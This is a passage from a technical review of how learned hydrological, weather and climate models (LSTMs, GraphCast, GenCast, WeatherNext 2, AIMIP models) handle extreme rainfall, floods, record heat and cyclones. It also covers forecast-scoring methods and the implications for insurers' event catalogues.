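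Baste and colleagues tested how the networks respond to extreme rain by replacing the observed rain on 201 very wet days in 25 catchments with design rainfall, the amount engineers expect at a given return period. The highest predicted flow in these tests was 60 mm a day, from 304 mm of rain. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days did not push the prediction higher.

In the three events with the most runoff, the 300-year rainfall was 39 per cent greater than the 50-year rainfall. The LSTM predicted 6 per cent more flow, and a hybrid model predicted 51 per cent more. Across the largest event in each of the 25 catchments, rain rose by 43 per cent, the LSTM's flow by 25 per cent and the hybrid's by 48 per cent. Hydrologists expect a larger share of rain to run off in extreme storms because the ground fills with water, but the LSTM predicted a smaller share. A flood catalogue based on the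 LSTM's predictions would understate the difference between its rarest events and its moderately rare ones.

The limit on tanh explains only part of this. During one-day storms, about 40 to 75 per cent of the units were near their limit, and more rain hardly changed that share. The gates were blocking the signal before it reached the output. In most one-day tests, the input gate kept the new rain out of the memory, or the forget gate discarded most of what was already there. Three-day storms brought more units to their limit.

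The storms in the experiment are invented, so there are no measured flows to compare the predictions with. Baste and colleagues also changed the rain without changing the temperature or sunshine that would accompany it, and applied rainfall for a single weather station to a whole catchment. These flaws make the exact flows doubtful, but they do not explain why the predictions stop at 60 mm.

### Attempts to raise the ceiling

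Larger networks and more varied data helped, but not enough.

| Model | Theoretical ceiling (mm/day) | Highest flow in the tests | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 units, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 units, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 units, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid, Swiss data | None | 144 | 183 |

Baste and colleagues also tried adding a penalty on the largest error. This raised the ceiling to about 101 mm, but the predicted flows in the tests did not rise to match, and overall accuracy fell. Replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable. A newer variant, the sLSTM, uses exponential gates that should let more of the signal through, but its ceiling was lower, at about 66 mm.

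The hybrid model did better because its neural network only sets the parameters of a conventional model, in which rain fills stores of water that drain into the river. The network also saturates, but the stores still pass on the extra rain. The model assumes that the stores respond nearly in proportion to rainfall, which may understate floods if the share of rain that runs off does grow. On the observed versions of the same 201 events, the hybrid's typical error was slightly larger than the LSTM's (1.22 against 1.08 mm a day).

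Tests on real floods give more mixed results. Baste and colleagues cite an experiment that withheld the most extreme US floods from training. An LSTM beat one of two conventional models and nearly matched the other. In the same setting, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* that a hybrid and an LSTM performed similarly, though the hybrid was slightly better on the most extreme events. Another hybrid, described in *QDeepGR4J* (2025), captured extreme flows but sometimes overestimated them and gave false alarms.

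Later work favours the hybrids more clearly for flood peaks. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) compared their hybrid with an hourly LSTM in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*. Overall accuracy was about the same, but for floods rarer than the 100-year level, the LSTM's median error in peak size was 59 per cent and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The two models used different rainfall data, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

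The problem also persists in a publicly released LSTM from the model family used in a global flood forecasting system. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) enlarged a simulated storm by up to ten times. The LSTM turned only 35 mm of the 526 mm of added rain into runoff, although the soil could hold no more than 320 mm. A simple model that conserves water exactly turned at least 56 per cent of the added rain into runoff. The LSTM's predicted flow also stayed near 0.3 mm a day through two years without rain. The LSTM ran with invented inputs for an average catchment, so these results may not describe the full forecasting system. A hybrid model passed the extreme-rain test but failed six others.

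Catastrophe modellers are also interested in this performance ceiling. *Investigating Factors Influencing Upper Bound Performance of ML-Based Streamflow Simulations* (Kumar, Jankowfsky and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Moody's, lists the training data, architecture and training objective among the factors that determine it.

### The same risk in an extreme value curve

A fitted extreme value curve can have a ceiling as well, like the one that the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest exceeded by 4.2 °C. But the curve extrapolates by an explicit formula, so an analyst can calculate what happens if its shape parameter is wrong. For the earlier rainfall example, with a location of 100 mm and a scale of 20 mm, the levels are:

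| Shape | 10-year rainfall (mm) | 300-year rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 140 | 187 |
| 0 | 145 | 214 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 254 |

A few decades of data could hardly distinguish these curves at the 10-year level, but they differ by 67 mm at the 300-year level. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, and a confidence interval for the shape gives some idea of the size of the error. An LSTM's prediction comes with no such interval. An analyst can compute the LSTM's theoretical ceiling from its weights, but finding the lower limit it reaches in practice takes experiments like those of Baste and colleagues. Comparing several trained networks doesn't solve this, because they have the same form and may all predict too low.

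An LSTM does have an advantage in a changing climate, because it takes the weather as an input. If heavy rain becomes more frequent, its simulated floods can become more frequent too, at least below the ceiling, whereas a stationary curve fitted to past flows stays the same.

The design rainfall in the Swiss experiment came from extreme value fits, so the true 300-year amounts could be well above or below those Baste and colleagues used. The LSTM's limit was the same at 304 mm of rain as at 1,000 mm, so this uncertainty affects only how often a river would reach it.

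## Can AI weather models forecast extremes they were not trained on?

AI weather models can often forecast weather unprecedented in one place if their training data include similar weather from elsewhere. They do much worse when the data contain nothing comparable, as researchers found when they removed every strong tropical cyclone from one model's training set. For record heat, a study from April 2026 found that a physics-based model outperformed AI models, while two studies from October 2026 found that newer AI models did better. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in how researchers score forecasts.

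An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to 10 or 15 days. Most of these models train on a version of the ERA5 reanalysis that starts in 1979. They are usually compared with physics-based forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In the years tested, ECMWF ran a single high-resolution forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states.

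*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 journal articles that compare the two approaches. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's HRES forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and its ensemble model, GenCast, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320. Those measures mostly average over the whole globe and all the days tested, so extremes hardly affect them.

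### Training a model without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled which storms were in a model's training data. They chose FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

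| Training data | What they removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Category 3–5), a quarter of the data | Stalled or weakened |
| Random removal | As many samples, but none with a strong cyclone | Like the full data |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Much of the skill recovered there |
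| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Much of the skill recovered there |

They trained five networks on each of the five datasets, each from different random starting weights, and tested all 25 on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states at an early stage of each storm and again at a later stage, which gave 5,100 forecasts per dataset at each stage.

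When FourCastNet was trained without strong cyclones, its forecasts starting a day before each storm reached 988 hPa followed the intensification for about a day. The predicted intensification then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. Forecasts starting a day after the storm passed 988 hPa showed it weakening. No forecast reached the observed minimum pressure. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

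The random-removal networks did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the failure of the networks trained without strong cyclones. Standard accuracy scores did not reveal this failure, because those networks forecast ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the others.

These networks were still trained on pressures below 988 hPa, which are common in storms outside the tropics. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their pressure and wind are related differently than in tropical cyclones, which draw energy from warm, moist air. Whether the training data cover a storm therefore depends on its combination of conditions, and checking one variable at a time can miss a combination that is absent from the data.

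Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped much more. Networks trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific still forecast intensification for all the storms there, and matched the full-data networks on 3 of 13. This experiment covers one older model and one hazard, but it shows more directly than any test on past records that missing examples caused the failure.

### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

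On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded the United Arab Emirates with about twice as much rain as any storm in the region in the models' training data. GraphCast still forecast it eight days ahead, a real case of a model learning from other regions. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain, and up to 259.5 mm elsewhere in the country.

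Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, attribute this to similar storms in other parts of the world. They call it translocation and distinguish it from extrapolation to storms stronger than any in the global data. Catastrophe modellers can also benefit from pooling data across places. For example, data from neighbouring weather stations showed that the 2021 heat in British Columbia was possible. A local record can therefore fall well within the range of a global training set, so local records are an imperfect test of extrapolation.

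### A test on 162,751 heat records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then checked twice-daily values from 2018 and 2020 against these limits. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell and time counts separately, so one large heatwave can produce thousands of heat records. Even so, only about one in 1,100 of the cases checked was a heat record.

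Over all cases, GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, generally forecast temperature better than HRES, and all three AI models, including Pangu-Weather, generally forecast wind better. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time, which is how far ahead a forecast looks. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, as though the forecasts for each location had a soft cap near its old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

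### Why squared-error training makes forecasts too mild

Two October studies dispute that conclusion, starting from the way these AI models are trained. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict an average. If $Y$ is the temperature that follows a given starting state and $c$ is the forecast, then

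$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \text{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-c)^2 ,$$

which is lowest when $c$ equals the mean of $Y$. Suppose a heatwave has an even chance of peaking at 36 °C or 42 °C. The best forecast by this measure is 39 °C, a temperature that will not occur in either case. HRES is a single physical simulation, so it can reach 42 °C. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that comparing it with an average is not like for like.

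Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that a perfect forecast of the mean would also show errors that grow with the margin of the record. To see why, split the temperature's departure from normal into a predictable part $M$, which is the mean forecast, and an unpredictable remainder. If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_e$, the average forecast before an outcome of $y$ is

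$$E[M \mid Y = y] = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_e^2}\,y .$$

With standard deviations of 4 °C and 3 °C, the fraction is 0.64. When the actual temperature is 15 °C above normal, the forecast averages 9.6 °C above normal, a shortfall of 5.4 °C. At 20 °C above normal, the shortfall grows to 7.2 °C. The mean forecast exceeds 15 °C above normal about one-fifteenth as often as the actual temperature. This forecast has no cap and uses all the available information, but it still has both faults that Zhang and colleagues found.

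Smoothing cannot explain the whole gap between HRES and the AI models, though. The gap was widest at short lead times, when little is uncertain and smoothing should be weakest. If the unpredictable part had a standard deviation of only 1 °C and the total variation stayed the same, smoothing would cause a shortfall of 0.6 °C at 15 °C.

The argument also doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on records that did occur. A physical simulation drawn at random from the correct distribution of outcomes would produce records as often as they really happen. But it would contain no more information than the mean forecast about which days will bring them, so it would underpredict those records by the same amount on average and have a larger squared error. HRES could beat a perfect mean forecast on observed records only if it had better information, a warm bias, or a reference dataset that favored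 it.

Wessel and colleagues found that HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, predicted higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80 per cent of heat records. They attribute this to averaging, which smooths the ensemble mean but not a single simulation. However, a random ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time, so something else must contribute, such as the finer grid of HRES.

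### The choice of reference

The reference dataset clearly matters for temperature. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, and they scored HRES against its own starting analysis, an estimate of current weather that combines observations with a recent forecast. This is common practice, but they had picked the records from ERA5. Picking the highest values in ERA5 also picks cases where ERA5's errors were on the hot side, and only the AI models were scored against those values. The HRES analysis was slightly less extreme on the same records.

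Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using one reference at a time. Two days ahead, all three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES beat them when the HRES analysis was the reference. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with every combination of references, so the AI models' weakness on wind records is more firmly established.

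Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the HRES analysis, scoring all the forecasts against that analysis, and HRES still performed better. Their result therefore does not depend entirely on scoring the models against different references, although the shared reference comes from the same model as the HRES forecasts.

### The forecaster's dilemma and proper scores

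Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred creates another problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts disaster every day scores well, because the false alarms never count. A fairer method includes every day and uses a proper score, which gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

The simplest example is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of an event and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

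$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) .$$

A lower score is better, and the score is lowest when $p = q$. The table compares an honest forecaster with an alarmist when the chance of a record is 2 per cent each day.

| Average Brier score | Always forecasts 2% | Always forecasts 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a record | 0.960 | 0.250 |
| Days without one | 0.0004 | 0.250 |
| All days | 0.020 | 0.250 |

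The alarmist seems almost four times as good as the honest forecaster on record days alone, but the honest forecaster is more than twelve times as good over all days.

The Brier score covers only whether a threshold is passed. To judge severity as well, researchers add up Brier scores for every level above a threshold $u$:

$$\int_u^\infty \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right]^2 dz .$$

This is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, and the second term is 1 if the outcome $y$ is no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. If $u$ is the old record, the score penalises both missed records and false alarms.

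Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the dilemma and ran several checks that count false alarms. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by the same multiple of their standard deviation, which can offset a tendency to be too mild. When HRES and GraphCast caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's record forecasts came true. HRES also did better in cases where both models had forecast a record.

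In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each forecast into probabilities before scoring it. Their method finds the probabilities that score best against the observed outcomes, provided that a higher forecast never implies a lower outcome. If temperatures usually reach 38 °C when the forecast is 36 °C, the conversion corrects for the difference. The resulting potential score measures how much information a forecast contains, even if its values are too mild.

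By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES in 2020 on record highs and lows for every variable and lead time tested. This suggests that its forecasts shift towards an extreme when one is likely, even if they don't shift far enough. But the conversion is fitted to outcomes from the same year it is used to score, and a forecaster wouldn't have those in advance. When Biegert and colleagues fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the achieved scores generally fell further behind the potential ones at more extreme thresholds. The fitted probabilities also cover only values that occurred in the fitting data, so the method can't correct forecasts of values beyond those.

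In their parallel test for 2022, all models used the same starting analysis and reference. HRES performed best on observed records, but by potential score it was consistently ahead only at short lead times.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Newer AI models avoid the problem of averaging by producing an ensemble. Google DeepMind's GenCast generates each member with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible weather state. The company's WeatherNext 2 is trained directly on a proper score. Wessel and colleagues compared 2022 land temperature forecasts from the operational versions of both models with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also included a post-processed version of the ECMWF ensemble, with its average and spread adjusted by a statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They defined a heat record as any temperature above the 1979–2017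 maximum for the same place, month and hour.

| | Physics ensemble | Post-processed physics | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records forecast per 100 observed, 3 days ahead | 68 | 139 | About 105 | 103 |

The ranges in the first row cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The physics ensemble missed the most records because its members were too similar and tended to be too cool. The post-processed ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, so a simple correction fixed most of the problem without changing the physics. But the share of missed records is not a proper score, and an ensemble can lower it just by spreading its members more widely. The post-processed ensemble did this to some extent, forecasting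 39 per cent more records than occurred. The AI ensembles also missed few records but overforecast far less, which is stronger evidence of skill.

These results again depend partly on which dataset is used as the reference. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The table uses the HRES analysis. With ERA5 as the reference, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI ensembles for records three days ahead, but a worse one at three and a half days.

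Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles missed 50–52 per cent of station records, compared with 62–63 per cent for the physics ensemble, and their Brier scores were 7 to 19 per cent better. The station comparison is the most convincing support for the paper's conclusion because it does not rely on either gridded reference, but it shows a smaller advantage for AI than the gridded comparisons do.

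### Far beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on events that broke records by larger margins. They measured the margin in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest value. Scored against ERA5, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at the old record, at every lead time from two to ten days. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted scores for heat were 18 to 34 per cent better at the old record and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations beyond it.

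That larger advantage is weak evidence that the AI ensembles are better at forecasting extreme heat that does occur. Only 28 cases of heat passed the higher threshold, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave. Three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble on those cases and gained only by giving fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. For equally extreme cold, with 203 cases, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble on the events that occurred.

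Results for wind were less consistent. ArchesWeatherGen, one of the four, outperformed the physics ensemble at every margin and lead time. WeatherNext 2 and a third system no longer outperformed it on the largest records at longer lead times, and the small GenCast was worse than the ensemble throughout. The wind speeds are averages over cells about 170 km wide at the equator, so these results cannot show how well a model forecasts damaging gusts.

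In a November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better. But the review covers only journal articles, so it omits both October studies, and nearly all the tests of records it includes used deterministic AI models, which produce a single forecast. For heat records, the newer evidence favours AI ensembles over the raw physics ensemble, at least when the record is broken by a modest margin.

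### Which records had the models already seen?

A record tests extrapolation only if it exceeds everything in the model's training data, and not all of these comparisons meet that condition.

| Study | AI model | Training data end in | Tested on | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | FourCastNet | 2015 | 2018–2023 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pangu-Weather, FuXi | 2017 | 2018 and 2020 (FuXi only 2020) | None |
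| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, 2020 test | 2019 | 2020 | Record baseline stops two years too early |
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, operational version | 2021 | 2020 | Test year is in the training data |
| Biegert and colleagues | GraphCast | 2019 | 2020 | None |
| Wessel and colleagues | WeatherNext 2 | 2021 | 2022 | Record baseline stops four years too early |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Four ensembles | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 | None in the record baseline |

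When the baseline stops too early, some "records" had already been exceeded in the model's training data. In a stable climate, a month's highest value in the test year has a 1 in 40 chance of beating the previous 39 years and a 1 in 44 chance of beating the previous 43. About 9 per cent of the months with a record in the WeatherNext 2 test would therefore not have had one against a baseline that ran to 2021. The equivalent figure for GraphCast in 2020 is about 5 per cent. Warming raises both figures, but probably not by enough to reverse the results. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a baseline that ran to 2021, and the AI ensembles still performed best on heat.

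The operational version of GraphCast did worse than HRES on the weather records set in 2020, even though its training data included them. Google DeepMind fine-tuned it on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021. *MAUSAM* (2025), an evaluation of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, gives the same period, and *Caravan MultiMet* (2024), a dataset of weather forecasts for river models, warns users not to evaluate this version on those years. Its worse performance therefore can't be a failure to extrapolate, which suggests that smoothing or the choice of reference was to blame. The neural network for Swiss rivers likewise could not reproduce some of the floods it had trained on.

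WeatherNext 2's scores for the test year, 2022, may slightly overstate its skill, because its developers chose its design partly by how well it did in that year. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced the model, describes using 2022 to compare designs during development and then training a final version on data that included 2022. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the archived forecasts for 2022 come from a version trained only up to 2021, so that version had not trained on the test year.

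### Better cyclone tracks, but weak winds

For insurers, tropical cyclones are a more important test than temperature. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, all from years after the models' training periods. The team comes from Inria, a French research institute, and the insurer AXA.

For each storm, the positions in an ensemble were turned into a probability map and scored by how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual path. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and the operational GenCast did so on 78 per cent. An earlier GenCast, trained only on ERA5, scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on 68 per cent of 106 storms in 2021–2023.

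Both operational AI models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. The AI models had some of the physics right, since their stronger winds went with lower pressures almost as closely as in the HRES analysis, but their whole range of winds was shifted towards weaker storms.

The training data may partly explain why the AI models underestimate cyclone winds. Cyclones in ERA5 are too weak, and the models' winds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on HRES analyses. A model could learn such data perfectly and still underestimate a hurricane, so weak winds alone don't prove that it cannot extrapolate. Whatever the cause, an insurer can tell from a good track forecast which buildings a storm will hit, but not how badly it will damage them.

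### Are AI models only interpolators?

Nguyen and Orfanos (2026) call AI weather models "empirical interpolators, not physical extrapolators" in *Forecasting What Has Never Happened*, a prize-winning essay for the Society of Actuaries. They cite the FourCastNet experiment, the Dubai storm and Storm Ciarán, which hit western Europe in 2023. Four AI models forecast Ciarán's structure and timing well but underestimated its strongest winds.

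Their warning about wind is sound, because small errors in wind speed produce larger errors in estimated damage. They calculate that if damage grows with the cube of the gust speed, a forecast of 45 m/s when the true gust is 50 m/s understates damage by 27 per cent. If damage instead grows with the cube of the excess above 25 m/s, the same error understates it by 49 per cent.

"Interpolator" is too strong as a general description of AI models. The essay attributes forecasts of extremes being too weak to squared-error training, but this does not apply to ensembles such as GenCast, which the essay recommends. Those ensembles have since outperformed the raw physics ensemble at forecasting record heat.

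There is also a counterexample for rainfall. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates storms from their initial rainfall. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data, judging extremity by duration and peak intensity together. StormGen still generated many storms more extreme than those left in the training data. This shows that a learned model can produce such events, but not that it produces them at the right rate.

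Interpolation is also hard to define for the whole atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that, with so many variables, nearly every new state lies outside the region enclosed by past ones. By that definition, AI models extrapolate every day. A more practical test is whether the training data contain storms that work in a similar way to the one being forecast and are at least as strong.

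Nguyen and Orfanos also say that insurers would hold too little capital for a 200-year loss if they relied only on AI forecasts to set it. That could happen if insurers fed the forecasts' weak winds directly into a loss estimate. But ten-day forecasts, whether from AI or physics-based models, don't estimate a 200-year loss.

### From a ten-day forecast to a 200-year loss

A forecast begins from an observed state of the atmosphere, and the long-run frequency of an extreme also depends on how often such states occur. If $x_0$ is the starting state and $Y$ the weather a few days later, the probability of exceeding a level $u$ is

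$$P(Y > u) = \int P(Y > u \mid x_0)\,p(x_0)\,dx_0 .$$

Forecast tests check only whether a model gets the chance of an extreme right, given the starting state. A model used to build an event catalogue must also get the probability of each starting state right.

Suppose a pattern of high pressure occurs on 1 per cent of summer days and gives a 2 per cent chance of record heat, so that it produces a record on 0.02 per cent of summer days. A model could forecast perfectly whenever it starts from this pattern, but generate the pattern half as often as it should when it runs freely. It would then produce half as many of these records as it should, and no test of short-range forecasts would reveal the error.

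The starting state also helps the AI model considerably, because it already includes the dry soil or the young cyclone. Physics-based systems generally supply both that state and the training data (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026). The test years came soon after the training data ended, so good results in 2022 or 2025 are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a much warmer climate.

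Better track forecasts would help insurers estimate their losses early when a storm is approaching, as AIR's clients wanted to do during Hurricane Andrew. For long-run estimates, a failed forecast is more informative than a successful one, because a model that weakens every Category 5 cyclone a few days into a forecast will probably also generate too few of them in a long simulation. Sun and colleagues warn that long simulations from such models may contain no reliable information about storms stronger than those in the training data. In that case, simulating thousands more years would not make the return periods of those storms any more certain.

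## Do learned models hold up when they simulate a warmer climate or build an insurer's event catalogue?

Learned weather models can forecast several days ahead in a much warmer climate, because the weather they start from is already warm. They have more difficulty keeping the climate warm throughout a long simulation. In a 2026 comparison of eight learned models, three cooled the land when researchers warmed the sea. Insurers have nevertheless begun to build event catalogues with learned models, which can simulate thousands of seasons with little computing power. Simulating more seasons reduces the random error in an estimated return period, but it doesn't correct errors in what the model has learned.

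### Ten-day forecasts from 1955 and 2049

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran three AI weather models in climates colder and warmer than their training data. They used GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's own AIFS, which also learned mainly from ERA5. They started a ten-day forecast from every day of 2023 and of 1955, which was about 1.4 °C colder. For the future they used the year 2049 from a detailed physics-based simulation, when the simulated world is about 1.5 °C warmer than in 2023.

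Typical temperature errors in 2049 were about as large as in 2023. They were somewhat larger in 1955, when there were fewer observations to determine the starting weather, but the forecasts were still skilful. The 2049 test was easier in one respect, because the simulation came from a version of ECMWF's physics-based model, and both AIFS and GraphCast had trained partly on data from that model.

The global average temperature drifted during the ten days, mostly towards the climate of the training data.

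| Forecasts started in | AIFS | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | +0.3 °C | +0.3 °C | −0.3 °C |
| 2023 | Near zero | Near zero | −0.3 °C |
| 2049 | −0.4 °C | Near zero | −0.7 °C |

Pangu-Weather cools by 0.3 °C in any climate, so the warmer start accounts for only about 0.4 °C of its drift in 2049, the same as for AIFS. GraphCast's average temperature stayed level in 2049 only because cooling over land offset warming over tropical oceans. All three models cooled the land, especially where 2049 differed most from 2023. They also cooled the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. The models have no sea-ice input, so the air there returned to temperatures typical of an ice-covered sea.

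A drift of 0.4 °C does little harm to a ten-day forecast, but it is more than a quarter of the warming between 2023 and 2049. If the drift continued at that pace, AIFS would lose all of the warming in under six weeks. The drift might slow, but a simulation of a whole season is long enough for it to affect the results.

### Decades of simulation over a prescribed ocean

Researchers can limit the drift by giving a model the sea-surface temperature throughout the simulation. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, did this with eight models from six groups. AIMIP, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, follows a format that climate scientists have used for physics-based models since 1989. The models train on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014. They then simulate the atmosphere from 1978 to 2024, given only the observed sea-surface temperature, sea ice and sunlight, and the last ten years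 serve as a test. AIMIP leaves out carbon dioxide because its concentration rises steadily, so a model could infer the date from it and learn when particular El Niños happened.

The groups also ran their models with the whole sea surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer. In physics-based models, this warms the land even more than the sea.

| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
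| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Close to ERA5 | Land warms more than sea |
| DLESyM | Close to ERA5 | Land warms more than sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 | General warming, no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Land cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Land cools |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Land cools |

The three models that fell behind the warming in the test decade are also the three that cooled the land. The ten withheld years therefore exposed the worst failures, but not all of them. The ArchesWeather models kept up with the recent warming and then missed the extra warming over land. DLESyM had a small advantage in the first test because its training data ran until June 2016. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movements from physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest, which may be why it copes well with a warmer sea.

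Some of the failures may come from how the models handle missing inputs. Several models need a sea temperature even for points on land and use a constant there (290 K in cBottle). The warmer-sea experiments left that constant unchanged, so the models received a combination of inputs that was absent from their training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ArchesWeather models also use a constant and still produced warming, while ACE2.1-ERA5 simulated cooling over land without using one.

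The experiment is artificial because real oceans do not warm evenly, and no observations exist to check the results. Henn and colleagues compared the learned models with one physics-based model, GFDL-CM4. Most of the learned models matched ERA5's average climate better than GFDL-CM4 did, but only the learned models were trained on ERA5.

### Matching the record for the wrong reason

A learned model can match past warming without having learned its cause. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in the same set of models. In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. Physics-based models run with observed sea temperatures give 0.63 to 1.06 °C. The AIMIP models give −0.28 to 1.18 °C, even though their training data included this warming. For several measures of temperature and humidity, the range of trends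 is two to six times as wide among the AIMIP models as among the physics-based ones. An insurer's results could therefore depend heavily on which learned model it chose.

Some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. Part of the warming in the ArchesWeather models comes from sudden temperature jumps at random dates between 1981 and 1994. One pattern of summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe also has a stronger trend in ERA5 than in any simulation, learned or physics-based. Storm tracks and heatwaves depend on such winds, so a model with the right average warming could still put the hazard in the wrong place.

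The clearest case of memorisation involves winds high above the equator, which switch between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months. *Climate in a Bottle* (2025) describes cBottle as a diffusion model that generates each state of the atmosphere directly, without stepping forward from the previous one. It therefore cannot carry a cycle forward in time. Its winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5 up to 2014 and −0.1 afterwards. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it matched each pattern of sea temperatures from the training years to the winds that had accompanied it, which stopped working once the patterns were new. Its year-to-year changes in land temperature remained accurate after 2014 because the sea largely determines them, but the land was 0.85 °C too cold on average.

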